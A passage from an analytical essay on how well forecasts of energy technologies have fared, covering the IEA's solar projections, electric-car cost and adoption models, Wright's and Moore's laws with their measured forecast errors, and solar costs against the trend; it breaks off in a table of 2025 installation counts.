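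Koomey was guessing about the IEA's model, but the agency has since given a similar reason. The 2025 *Outlook* attributes the flat additions under current policies to "mounting integration challenges", in a passage quoted in Sustainability by Numbers' *Will oil and gas consumption keep rising through 2050?* (2025). These challenges are real, but Koomey could not see why they should start to limit growth in the first year of every projection when they had done so little to slow it until then.

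Each new edition raised the starting point to match the latest data but kept the same slope. This kind of update looks like learning, yet it leaves the error as large as before. If additions grow at a steady rate g and a forecaster projects no growth, the log error after n years is:

log error = −n × ln(1 + g)

Additions rose tenfold between 2015 and 2024, or about 29% a year. At that rate, a flat projection is too low by a factor of 3.6 after five years, whatever level it starts from, so a new flat projection made a year later is just as far off after five years. A flat projection is also identical to the "nothing changes" baseline, so it has no skill by definition.

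### The IEA's reply

In November 2015 a *Guardian* journalist asked the IEA's head, Fatih Birol, about the agency's low solar projections. Birol said the agency bases its projections on government support on the day it makes them, and raises them if support increases the next year. He added that the solar numbers in the IEA's climate-driven scenario, which assumes strong support, were "on the dot".

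If unexpectedly strong policy caused the gap, the scenarios that assumed strong policy should have come close to the real figures, but in the longer run they did not. In *Hits and Misses*, Pielke (2025) reviewed data that Lopez and colleagues had collected from three decades of *Outlooks*. From 2010 onwards, the scenarios that the IEA designed to meet climate goals also projected solar additions far below the real ones. Governments could in theory have done even more than those scenarios assumed, but that is hard to believe given Birol's own statement in 2019, in *Committed to a secure and sustainable energy future for all*, that the world was moving in "exactly the opposite direction" from an early peak and rapid decline in emissions. Support for solar may still have been stronger than support for the rest of climate policy, in which case Birol would be partly right that policy caused the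 gap.

The IEA's shorter-term forecasts were also too low, and the agency could not defend these by saying that it was only working through assumptions. In May 2021 it raised its forecast for wind and solar growth by 25%, six months after its previous forecast (Evans 2021, *‘Exceptional new normal’*). The trade publication PV Tech called for the agency's solar forecasts to carry a warning because they had so often fallen short of actual installations (*Is the IEA continuing to downplay global solar growth?*).

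So the model was at fault as well as the policy assumptions, though its fault was specific to fast-growing technologies. Pielke found that the IEA's policy-based scenarios matched total world energy demand well. That total rises slowly and almost in a straight line, which suits a method based on the assumption that the near future will look like the present.

### Is it fair to score a scenario?

Many people read the IEA's scenarios as forecasts, although the IEA says they are not. Newspapers covering the 2025 edition reported that oil and gas use would keep rising to 2050, which was the result under current policies. Brett Guthrie and Bob Latta, who chair energy committees in the US House of Representatives, complained in a letter that "IEA forecasts" had wrongly put peak oil and gas demand before 2030 (House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairmen Guthrie, Latta*). That peak came from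 a stated policies scenario, and 2030 had not yet arrived. On the other side of American politics, a senior Energy Department official cited the same projections to defend a pause in approvals of gas exports, according to Axios' *IEA defends energy outlooks in letter to GOP* (2024).

A scenario does not become its author's prediction just because a reader mistakes it for one. But Pielke argues that a scenario must be plausible to be useful in practice, and the IEA seems to agree. In the 2024 letter that Axios obtained, Birol defended the projected peak in fossil fuel demand as within the mainstream, which would be irrelevant if the scenario were only an exercise in logic. In 2019 he also accepted that the agency had a "huge responsibility" as the leading energy body.

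It is fair to score a scenario as a guide, by how far off a government or investor would have been after planning around it, but that score does not measure what the IEA believed. To judge the model itself, a scorer has to check whether the scenario's assumptions came true, or look at a companion scenario with different assumptions, as with the climate scenarios above.

The scorer also has to choose one scenario in advance. For most years the obvious choice is New Policies or stated policies, because readers and critics treated it as the baseline. The choice is harder from 2025, when the IEA put current policies first in the report and discussed it and stated policies almost equally often. Assuming that policy stays frozen is not neutral either, as Birol pointed out in 2024 about the old current policies scenario, which left out measures that governments had announced.

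### What makes an electric car cheaper

Banks and market researchers usually begin with the total cost of ownership, which is a car's purchase price minus its resale price, plus fuel, maintenance, insurance and tax. An electric car typically costs more to buy and less to run. If it costs $3,000 more to buy and saves $1,000 a year, the buyer recovers the difference in three years.

The payback period matters because buyers want to recover the extra cost quickly. Mosquet, Zablit and colleagues (2018), in *The Electric Car Tipping Point*, a BCG report, found that 25 to 40% of consumers would buy an electrified car once payback fell to three years. They counted ordinary hybrids as electrified, so the result does not apply directly to plug-in cars. Payback also depends heavily on how far the car is driven. A New York taxi covers about 70,000 miles a year, so a hybrid taxi recovers its extra cost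 early in its three-year life.

Forecasters then look for price parity, the year in which an electric car costs no more than a similar petrol one. The Swiss bank UBS went to unusual lengths to find it. In 2017 its analysts bought a Chevrolet Bolt, a new electric car with a 238-mile range and a $37,000 price, and took it apart piece by piece. UBS described it as the first real mass-market electric car, according to Livewire Markets' *What can you learn from ripping apart an electric car?*

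From the parts in the teardown, UBS estimated that the Bolt cost $28,700 to build, well below what it had expected. The motor had three moving parts, compared with 113 in the engine of a Volkswagen Golf, so UBS estimated maintenance at $255 for the Bolt and $610 for the Golf. Forecourt Trader reported that UBS used these figures to forecast when ownership costs would match those of conventional cars: 2018 in Europe, 2023 in China and 2025 in the United States.

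UBS expected electric cars to reach parity for drivers before carmakers. It estimated that General Motors was losing $7,400 on every Bolt, mainly because it made so few (Zemo's *EVs to be the most disruptive car category since Model T Ford*). The NZ Herald reported that carmakers were not expected to earn normal profits on electric cars until 2023, five years after European drivers would break even. In between, companies would have little reason to sell more than regulators required. Scoring a parity forecast therefore requires knowing whether it refers to drivers or carmakers.

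UBS raised its forecast of electric car sales in 2025 by half, to 14% of the world market, but a teardown cannot show how buyers will respond to a lower cost. Patrick Hummel, who led the research, said people "focus on the sticker price" and underestimate the savings in running costs (Autovista24's *EV TCO forecast to meet petrol parity by next year* (2017)). He meant that electric cars were a better deal than people thought, but if buyers do look mainly at the sticker price, parity in ownership costs will raise sales less than the model implies.

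### From costs to sales

BloombergNEF's *Hitting the EV Inflection Point* (2021), a study of Europe commissioned by the campaign group Transport & Environment, describes the next steps in detail. For the first five years, BloombergNEF's analysts list the electric models that carmakers have announced, estimate how many each could sell given its size, range and price, and then adjust for subsidies and regulation. They barely use cost curves for this period.

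They count car models because people can only buy what carmakers offer. In 2018 electric car sales in the United States rose by 80%, and a new car, the Tesla Model 3, made up 39% of those sales. In Poland and Hungary, subsidies could cover more than 15% of the price of an electric car in 2020, yet few people bought one. BloombergNEF suggested that no carmaker was yet offering the kind of car the average buyer there wanted.

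For later years, the analysts use an experience curve for batteries to estimate when electric cars will reach price parity in each size class. They compare the falling price with what people in each country spend on cars to calculate how many buyers could afford an electric car. They then use an adoption curve to project how quickly those buyers will switch.

Adoption curves of this kind go back to a model that Frank Bass published in 1969. Rhodium Group's *Projecting Vehicle Sales* (2023) lists them among the three most popular tools for forecasting car sales, along with models of how consumers choose between products and simulations of many individual buyers. The version in BloombergNEF's *Electric Vehicle Outlook 2024* (2024) is:

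sales this year = (p + q × S ÷ M) × (M − S) × price factor

S is the number of electric cars sold so far, and M is the number that could eventually replace petrol cars. The coefficient p covers people who buy regardless of what others do, and q covers people who copy earlier buyers. The price factor is the ratio of an electric car's ownership cost to a petrol car's, raised to a negative power. It is below 1 while electric cars cost more to own and above 1 once they cost less.

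The table shows how this works for an imaginary market of 100 million cars, with p = 0.01, q = 0.4 and a power of −2. BloombergNEF fits its own values to past sales.

| Sold so far (millions) | Yearly sales if electric costs 20% more | Same cost | 20% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| 50 | 7.3 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| 90 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 5.8 |

Yearly sales rise as buyers copy one another and fall when few potential buyers remain, so cumulative sales follow an S-curve. BloombergNEF estimates the speed of adoption from cars already sold, whereas Arbib and Seba took their ten-year timeline from earlier disruptions. BloombergNEF also reduces M where people would have trouble charging a car. But M, p and q are hard to estimate when a market has only a few years of sales and subsidies have influenced most of them.

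Falling costs could raise adoption in the 2021 study's model in a way they apparently could not in the IEA's solar scenarios. BloombergNEF did not assume that Europe would meet its legal emissions targets for 2030, or that governments would add any other regulatory support up to 2035. Battery-electric cars still rose to just over half of projected car sales in 2030 and 85% in 2035, because batteries kept getting cheaper. But BloombergNEF also wrote that such high shares would depend on buyers continuing to get some financial help, so the projection still depended partly on policy.

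### The case for caution

BloombergNEF's model also shows why the mix of cars in use can change slowly even when sales change fast. In 2023 there were about 1.3 billion passenger cars in the world, and people bought about 78 million new ones. At that rate, replacing every car would take nearly 17 years even if all new cars were electric from the start. In the 2024 outlook, electric cars make up 73% of sales in 2040 but less than half of the cars in use. Forecasts of oil demand, electricity use or emissions depend on the cars in use. Arbib and Seba could forecast a faster change only by assuming that people would give up working cars to ride in robotaxis.

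Countries also start adopting a technology at different times. Each may follow a steep S-curve, but BloombergNEF notes that the world total looks closer to a straight line because some countries are slowing while others have barely begun. A forecaster who takes the curve from Norway, where plug-in cars made up 76% of sales in 2020, and applies it to the world will expect change much too soon.

Electric car sales also depend on chargers, power lines and politics, none of which follows an experience curve. Before the 2024 outlook, several European governments had cut their subsidies earlier than expected, and carmakers including Ford and Mercedes-Benz had lowered their targets. In June 2026 BloombergNEF (2026) slightly reduced its long-term outlook, citing a rollback of American regulations and a maturing market in China, even though the Iran war had raised petrol prices and drawn more buyers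 to electric cars.

For solar power, the argument is that exponential growth has to end. If annual additions grew tenfold again in nine years, the world would be installing about 5,400 gigawatts a year by 2033, more than twice its total solar capacity in 2024. *Sustainability by Numbers* suggests that installations probably haven't peaked but that only a few doublings are left. China installs so much of the total that other countries would struggle to make up for a slowdown there.

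These obstacles are a good reason to expect growth to slow at some point, but a forecaster also has to estimate when. For cars, the estimate can be based on the age at which owners scrap them and the number of homes with somewhere to charge. Edition after edition of the IEA's solar scenarios projected that growth would stop almost immediately. A flat projection repeated every year will eventually come true, but that will be little evidence of the forecaster's skill.

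## Statistical forecasts of technology costs

A third group of forecasters also extends past cost trends, but tries to measure how wrong such forecasts usually are. They are mostly academic statisticians and economists, many of them at Oxford University or the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico. They take a simple rule, use it to predict the past costs of dozens of products, and record the errors. They then use those errors to decide how wide a range to put around a forecast. RethinkX and ARK Invest use the same kinds of cost curve but mostly published single figures for future costs.

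### Two laws that look alike

Wright's law is the formula that ARK Invest uses. With b as a positive number, it is:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

As before, a is the cost of the first unit. A b of 0.322 gives a learning rate of 20%.

Moore's law ties cost to time instead. Gordon Moore, a former head of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use his name for any cost that falls by a constant percentage each year:

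cost = c × (1 − r)^t

Here c is the cost at the start, r is the yearly fall and t is the number of years.

Production of successful products usually grows by a fairly steady percentage, and then the two laws give the same answer. If cumulative production grows by a fraction g each year, Wright's law becomes Moore's law with a yearly fall of:

r = 1 − (1 + g)^(−b)

The table shows this for a product that initially costs $100 and has a 20% learning rate. Cumulative production doubles every two years, so Wright's law implies that costs fall by 10.6% a year. In the last column, production growth slows after year 4, so the next doubling takes four years.

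| Year | Doublings | Wright's law | Moore's law (10.6% a year) | Wright's law if growth slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | 1 | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| 4 | 2 | $64 | $64 | $64 |
| 6 | 3 | $51 | $51 | $57 |
| 8 | 4 | $41 | $41 | $51 |

Four cuts of 20% lower the cost by 59%, not 80%, because each cut applies to what remains after the last one. The first four years of data fit both laws equally well. When production growth slows, Moore's law still predicts a cost of $41 in year 8, but Wright's law predicts $51.

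The two laws agree just as closely on real data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) fitted both to 41 years of solar panel prices. Wright's law gave a learning rate of 23%, which, given the growth of cumulative production, implies that the logarithm of the price fell by 0.1209 a year. Moore's law gave 0.1213.

Cumulative production grows smoothly even when yearly output doesn't, because one good or bad year barely changes the total. Lafond and colleagues derived a formula implying that if output grows by about 10% a year, the growth of cumulative production fluctuates less than a quarter as much as the growth of output. Researchers therefore need products whose output surged or slumped for years to distinguish Wright's law from Moore's law, and the available data contain few of these.

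### Testing the laws on past costs

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six formulas for forecasting costs, using 10 to 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy technologies and beer. They tested the formulas by hindcasting. For every past date they could, they fitted each formula only to the earlier years, forecast the later years and recorded the log error.

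| Formula | What cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best forecasts |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production a year earlier | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Close behind, weaker over long periods |
| Goddard | Production in that year | Weaker over short periods |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and yearly production | Weaker over long periods |
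| Nordhaus | Cumulative production and time | Fitted the past well, forecast badly |

The formulas that combined two causes did worse than Wright's law alone, because an extra term lets a formula fit random variation in the past data that won't repeat. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

Errors grew with time for all the formulas, with the square root of the log error rising by about 0.025 for each extra year. When Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar panels, they expected to be off by a factor of about two in 2020 and about five in 2030.

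Wright's law had an advantage in this comparison because its forecasts used actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would not have. Lafond and colleagues gave it the same advantage in their hindcasts of 51 technologies, and it still only slightly outperformed Moore's law. They concluded that Moore's law is simpler and almost as accurate for forecasting cost in a given year if production grows as usual.

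### How errors grow

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) calculated the expected size of a forecast's error in advance. They treated cost as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the cost changes each year by an average amount (the drift) plus a random shock. The shocks have lasting effects, so if a shortage raises the price this year, the next forecast starts from the higher price and does not assume a return to the old trend line.

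This gives a formula for the expected error:

expected squared log error = K² × (h + h² ÷ m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, h is how many years ahead the forecast looks, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term, h, covers future shocks, which accumulate over time. The second term covers error in the estimated trend. If costs really fall 8% a year on average and the forecaster estimates 10%, the gap between forecast and actual costs tends to widen every year.

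For solar panels, K is about 0.15. A ten-year forecast based on 33 yearly changes has a typical log error of 0.54, or a factor of 1.7. With only five yearly changes, the typical log error is 0.82, or a factor of 2.3.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, each using only six years of prices and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They attributed this to persistence, meaning that a year in which costs fall unusually fast tends to be followed by another. After they added a term for persistence, the predicted errors matched the real ones well.

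The match between expected and actual forecast errors is weaker evidence for the method because the strength of the persistence was chosen to fit those same errors. Estimating it directly from the price series gave a much lower value, which made the forecast ranges too narrow. But only one number was adjusted to fit thousands of forecasts across 20 horizons, which left little room to force a match.

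Persistence matters most for unlikely outcomes. Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Without persistence, their formula would give a chance of about 1%.

Other researchers have tested the approach on measures besides cost. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes how Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to transistor counts for computer processors from 1970 to 2014. All the counts for 2014 to 2018 fell within the predicted range, although four years is a short test of a trend fitted to 44 years of data.

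The three main cost studies described above share an author, the Oxford complexity scientist J. Doyne Farmer, and draw on much of the same database. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if three separate teams had reached the same result with different data.

### Models against experts

Governments and companies often ask specialists what a technology will cost. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared such judgments with forecasts from Wright's and Moore's laws for six energy technologies. It checked forecasts starting from various past years against costs in 2019. The models had central estimates closer to the actual cost than the experts did, and ranges that contained it more often. The experts' ranges for 2030 were generally narrower than the models', which implies greater certainty despite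 a worse record.

Experts may be cautious for social reasons. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict that costs will fall 80% within ten years. But experts have also been too optimistic. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Both the cautious and the optimistic forecasts departed from the technology's cost history.

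Both the models and the experts underestimated progress in almost all six technologies, but this does not show that trend extrapolation is always too cautious. In Farmer and Lafond's larger sample, the few forecasts that looked more than eleven years ahead tended to be slightly too optimistic. Meng and colleagues studied a single period, and the costs of the energy technologies they chose moved together. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an article from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, quotes the researchers' own warning about this.

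### Applying the method to the energy transition

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, used Wright's law with measured errors to estimate whether replacing fossil fuels would cost or save money. They first collected 2,905 projections, made by large models that combine energy, the economy and the climate, of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs fell by 15% a year. After ten years, the cost implied by the average projection was almost four times the actual cost, a log error of +1.36.

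In 2010, researchers published a forecast of 2020 solar costs based on Wright's law, a simple cost curve. The forecast, which had no error ranges, was far more accurate than the projections in those models or from the IEA. This is especially useful evidence because the researchers could not have adjusted their method to fit the result.

Way and colleagues then built their own model in four steps:

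1. They wrote down three paths for the world's energy supply. Fossil fuels disappear by around 2050 in the fast path and by around 2070 in the slow one, and remain dominant in the third.
2. They used Wright's law to forecast the cost of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolyzers (machines that make hydrogen from water and electricity) along each path.
3. They forecast oil, coal and gas prices with a different rule, in which prices fluctuate but drift back towards a long-run average. After inflation, these fuels cost about as much as they did 140 years ago.
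4. They simulated many possible futures for each path and added up the cost of the whole system to 2070.

The fast path came out cheaper than staying with fossil fuels in about 80% of cases. The expected saving was about $12 trillion with future costs discounted by 1.4% a year, and about $5 trillion at 5%. These estimates exclude the benefits of avoiding climate damage and air pollution.

Individual costs remained very uncertain. On the fast path, the 95% range for solar electricity in 2050 ran from about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour. The overall result could be more certain because the fast path saves money on fuel across most of the possible range.

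The 80% is the chance that the fast path would be cheaper if the world followed it. Way and colleagues did not estimate how likely the world is to follow it, but they expected that staying on it for the next decade would probably require policies to support demand.

### Does production cause the fall in cost?

Wright's law can hold without learning by doing, a common explanation in which engineers find more ways to cut costs as their company makes more units. Falling costs can themselves cause production to rise, because lower prices attract buyers. Research, larger factories and cheaper materials can also cut costs.

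Suppose research alone cuts a product's cost by 10% a year, and cumulative production grows by 30% a year because the product keeps getting cheaper. Wright's law would fit these figures perfectly, with a learning rate of 24%, even though making more units had not lowered the cost.

Lafond and colleagues accept that nobody has shown that more production causes costs to fall. They cite Funk and Magee, who found that some technologies improved significantly before companies had made many of them. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production predicted costs better than yearly production over short periods. They took this as a sign that learning reduces costs, in addition to the savings from large factories. This evidence is weak because cumulative production usually rises so smoothly that it could just be tracking the passage of time.

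Wright's law and Moore's law predict the same cost if production keeps growing at the same rate, so a forecaster who expects that doesn't need to choose between them. The choice matters to a government deciding whether to subsidize a technology. Under Wright's law, early purchases make later ones cheaper. Under Moore's law, the price falls regardless of purchases, so the government could save money by waiting. Way and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they repeated their analysis with Moore's law, so their main result does not depend on which law is right.

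Forecasters must also decide which production to count. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) examines this for electrolyzers, which come in several types and need a lot of other equipment and installation work. A forecaster could combine all types worldwide or treat each type, region and part of the cost separately. All these choices are defensible, but they can give very different projections even with the same learning rate. The error ranges in Way and colleagues' forecasts come from past fluctuations around one curve, so they do not include uncertainty about which curve to draw.

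### Which technologies get into the data

A product enters these databases only if someone recorded its cost and output for years. Products that failed early leave little data, and researchers are more likely to publish a cost curve if it slopes downwards. Lafond and colleagues took most of their data from published experience curves and warned of a strong sample bias. Many of their series cover industrial chemicals and come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972.

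Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because they showed no clear improvement. These included nuclear power, crude oil, petrol, corn and refined sugar. They judged improvement from each complete series, including the years they would later forecast, which someone forecasting at the time could not have done. A technology whose costs fell for six years and then rose for ten might have looked promising at first, but could have been left out of the test because of the later rise.

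To test whether the sample affected their results, they repeated the analysis 10,000 times, each time leaving out a random half of the technologies. The results barely changed, so the findings did not depend on a few unusual products, but this test cannot correct for products missing from the original sample.

The defence of the method is that it extends each technology's own trend rather than assuming that every cost falls. If a product's cost has stayed flat for twenty years, the forecast is also roughly flat. Way and colleagues say that the vast majority of technologies have not become much cheaper after inflation. Selection bias is therefore a more serious problem for new technologies, which have only a few years of falling costs to extend, than for solar panels, which have decades of data.

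### Floors and breaks in the trend

Many energy models include a floor cost, below which a technology's price can't fall. Modellers add floors partly because, without them, falling costs and rising sales can reinforce each other until the model projects impossibly fast solar installation. Way and colleagues found that real solar costs had repeatedly fallen below these floors, and knew of no evidence to support using them.

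Some products have a cost floor that forecasters can measure. Fuel made up about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity when Farmer and Lafond wrote, and the price of coal has no long-term downward trend. Even if all other costs fell to zero, the electricity would still cost about 40% as much as before, unless plants burned less coal per unit of electricity. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) separates commodities such as coal from technologies for this reason.

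Material prices affect solar panels too. In 2021 a jump in the price of polysilicon, the main raw material, pushed panel prices up, and Gambhir told Quartz that there "could be floors these prices smash into". But such shortages usually end when suppliers expand. Prices would hit a lasting floor only if a material stayed expensive and manufacturers could neither replace it nor use less of it. Panels are only part of the cost of solar electricity, and the other parts have fallen more slowly, so a forecast for panels will be too optimistic if applied to the whole system.

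The rate at which costs fall can also change. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) finds that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit has followed Wright's law closely, but with a break around 2010, after which it fell faster. Its central forecast is a drop from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040, assuming that the mass sent into orbit keeps growing by 13.3% a year, its average since 2010. This implies that the cost more than halves with each doubling of the total mass launched, a much steeper fall than for solar panels. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the trends since 2010 continuing.

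Farmer and Lafond's error ranges allow for breaks in trend, because their 53 price histories contain several. The ranges should be wide enough if future breaks are about as common and as large as past ones, but they don't account for a disruption unlike any in the data.

### Technologies that got more expensive

Nuclear power is the usual counterexample to the idea that experience makes things cheaper. Companies built many reactors in the 1970s, when nuclear generation was growing about as fast as solar and wind have recently. Yet the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States rose two- or threefold.

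Nuclear power's cost history is evidence against the belief that every new technology gets cheaper, but much weaker evidence against extrapolation. A forecaster who extended the trend in nuclear costs would have predicted that they would stay high or rise. When Way and colleagues modelled a future in which nuclear power replaces most fossil fuels, it cost about $25 trillion more than keeping fossil fuels, at a 1.4% discount rate. That result assumes that the costs of new reactors follow the historical trend. Someone who expects a new design to depart from that trend needs evidence other than a cost curve.

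Researchers have tried to predict which technologies will improve. Small, standard products such as solar panels tend to get cheaper faster than large ones built to order, but Way and colleagues note that this explains only a small part of the differences between technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a newer method by Sievert and colleagues. They ask experts how complex a design is and how much it must be adapted to each site, then use the answers to estimate a range of learning rates. When they checked the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83 to 100% of the projected cost range overlapped with real costs. Experts can judge complexity and the need for adaptation well, but the check covered only three technologies.

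### What a cost forecast leaves out

A cost curve can't be used to predict when a technology will first work, because it begins only when there is a cost to record. In 2017 driverless rides had no price history, so no statistical method could have supplied a launch date. Even once there are prices, a forecaster needs several years of them. Farmer and Lafond used six years of data for each forecast in their main tests. Because there was little data on electrolyzers, their costs were harder to predict in Way and colleagues' hindcasts than those of solar, wind or batteries, and the forecast ranges were much wider.

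The method also measures progress by cost per unit. This works well for electricity, because a kilowatt-hour does not change, but less well for televisions, which have improved so much that a set today is hardly the same product.

Cost forecasts do not predict how many people will buy a technology, either. In an appendix, Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the growth of solar energy and found that it could reach 20% of the world's energy use by 2027. They added that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from a steady exponential, and that they had no good error estimates for it. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), a thesis supervised by Farmer and Lafond, identifies biases in the standard ways of fitting adoption curves and develops a method that uses the patterns of past technologies. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies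 in European countries* (2025) suggests that small products such as solar panels, heat pumps and electric cars can spread quickly, but that their growth is hard to forecast because it depends on many non-technical conditions that vary between countries, and because forecasters often have few years of data.

In *Is a solar future inevitable?*, Nijsse, Mercure and colleagues (2022) tried to combine cost and adoption in one model, which covers 24 ways of generating electricity in 70 regions. In the model, investors choose a technology more often as it gets cheaper, and the extra production lowers its cost again. How long existing plants last and how long new ones take to build limit the speed of change. They assumed that governments would add no new policies.

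In the central result, solar supplies 56% of the world's electricity in 2050, and the share from fossil fuels falls from 62% in 2020 to 21%. The IEA's stated policies scenario at the time had solar supplying 20% in 2050. Nijsse and colleagues also ran the model many times with different assumptions, and solar supplied more than half of the electricity in 72% of the runs.

That 72% is how often the model gives a certain result when its inputs change, so it is not comparable to a probability from Farmer and Lafond's method, which is based on how often real forecasts went wrong. Nijsse and colleagues say that forecasts of this kind can be reliable for at least 15 to 20 years, but 2050 is 30 years after the model's starting point. They left out several possible obstacles, including extreme weather that leaves grids short of power, a lack of finance in poorer countries, and opposition from places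 that would lose jobs. New mines for the necessary metals take 16.5 years to open on average.

In the model, a faster fall in solar costs made little difference to adoption, because solar power was already much cheaper than the alternatives. Delays mattered more, and if slow grid expansion doubled the time needed to build solar plants, solar's median share in 2050 fell by 16 percentage points.

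## Solar: did costs and installations follow the curve?

Solar power is the best test of the cost curves, because its price record goes back to the 1970s and several organizations count installations every year. Costs fell roughly as fast as the long-run trend implied. Installations grew much faster than energy agencies and market researchers expected, but much more slowly than the boldest forecasters predicted.

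### Cost: the models against the trend

In the 2,905 projections that Way and colleagues collected, the average projection was for the cost of solar systems to fall 2.6% a year from 2010 to 2020. It actually fell 15% a year. The projections came from nine modelling teams taking part in a joint comparison of their models, and every team projected a fall of less than 6% a year. Even a 6% annual fall would have left the 2020 cost at 2.7 times its actual level.

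Under Wright's law, part of the error could come from the models underestimating how much companies would build. But Way and colleagues also looked at projections of the cost of solar electricity, taking only those that assumed the strongest climate policy and the fastest innovation. These were also too high, including the IEA's.

In November 2015 the Energy Watch Group, a critic of the IEA, said that solar investment costs had already reached the levels that year's *World Energy Outlook* forecast for 2025 to 2040, according to pv magazine's *IEA renewables forecast "inadequately low" includes "serious errors" says NGO* (2015). If so, the date error was at least 10 years, with costs falling sooner than forecast. But costs differ widely between countries, and comparing the IEA's figures with the cheapest projects gives a bigger gap than comparing them with the average.

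Simple extrapolation did better. In 2017 Arbib and Seba gave a module price of 33 cents a watt and a long-run decline of 11.4% a year. Nine more years at that rate would bring the price to 11 cents a watt in 2026. They did not publish a price for 2026, so this tests the trend rather than their own forecast. In a Korean newspaper article, *中 태양광 모듈 가격 다시 급락*, Kim (2026) reported that some Chinese modules were selling in July 2026 for less than 0.70 yuan a watt, or about 10 cents.

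The trend looks too optimistic when compared with a different price. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) gives a typical module cost of 26 cents a watt in 2023, while the extended trend gives 16 cents. Arbib and Seba probably started from a low market price rather than a world average.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 2,905 projections, system cost in 2020 | 77% of 2010 cost | 20% | +1.36 |
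| A fall of 6% a year, faster than any of them | 54% of 2010 cost | 20% | +1.01 |
| Arbib and Seba's trend, typical module in 2023 | 16 cents a watt | 26 cents | −0.49 |
| Arbib and Seba's trend, cheap Chinese module in 2026 | 11 cents a watt | 10 cents | +0.10 |

The rows cover periods of six to ten years and use different measures of cost, so small differences between them are not very meaningful. But the average model was wrong by a factor of almost four, while the trend was wrong by a factor of 1.6 at most.

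RethinkX claims this success for Seba. Its ten-year review of his 2014 book puts the fall in solar capital costs since publication at more than 66%, or about 10% a year. It also describes solar in 2014 as ten times more costly than today, a fall of 90%, so the two figures can't refer to the same cost. The review doesn't give the cost Seba predicted for 2024, so it supports his view that costs would keep falling quickly, but not the accuracy of any particular number.

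### Prices and costs can part ways

The 10-cent module price calls for some caution, because Chinese manufacturers have built far more factories than the market needs. The leading companies together lost more than 10 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *Top Chinese PV players' combined deficit tops RMB10 billion in H1 2026*). Wright's law describes what a product costs to make. When makers sell at a loss, the price exaggerates how much that cost has fallen, and prices could rise again once the weakest companies close.

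Trade policy can instead push the price up. American module prices rose by 35.1% in the three months before new import measures were due on 4 December 2026, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026). The rise did not mean that American factories and installers had become worse at making or installing panels, but a scorer who used American prices would find the cost trend failing in the same months when Chinese prices seemed to confirm it.

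### From panels to electricity

Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate the cost of solar electricity as:

cost of electricity = (investment × yearly capital charge + upkeep) ÷ yearly output

The capital charge is the share of the investment that the owner must pay back to lenders and investors each year. In 2023 it ranged from about 5% to 20% across countries. The module cost $260 per kilowatt, and the rest of the investment, including frames, wiring, permits and labour, cost $300 to $900 per kilowatt. Upkeep costs about 1% of the investment each year.

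Suppose a solar plant costs $860 per kilowatt, with $260 for modules and $600 for everything else. If the annual capital charge is 8% and the plant produces 15% of what it would in constant full sun, its electricity costs about $59 per megawatt-hour. That would fall to $41 if the modules were free, and rise to $111 if the capital charge doubled to 16%. So a forecaster could predict module prices perfectly and still be badly wrong about the cost of solar electricity in a country with high interest rates.

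Baumgärtner and Farmer collected data from 65 countries and found that solar investment costs other than modules had fallen by about 12% a year, the same rate as modules. This weakens the worry that these other costs lagged behind. By contrast, wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year since 1980, but the other costs of a wind farm have not fallen. Capital charges do not follow a cost curve either, since they drifted down between the 1990s and 2020, then rose with interest rates from 2022.

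Way and colleagues forecast a range of $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour for 2050, which nobody can score yet. Baumgärtner and Farmer had four more years of data, and their central forecast for 2050 is about $8 if costs fall at a steady yearly rate. Under Wright's law it is $12 to $15, because they expect production growth to slow. Both results lie well inside the earlier range. That is mildly reassuring, but Farmer worked on both studies, and they share many methods.

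### Which count to use

Organizations disagree about how much solar capacity the world installed even after the year has ended.

| Source | Added in 2025 (gigawatts) |
|---|---|
| IEA, April 2026 | 605 |
| IEA, November 2026 | 634 |
| BloombergNEF | 655 |
| SolarPower Europe, an industry association | 664 |

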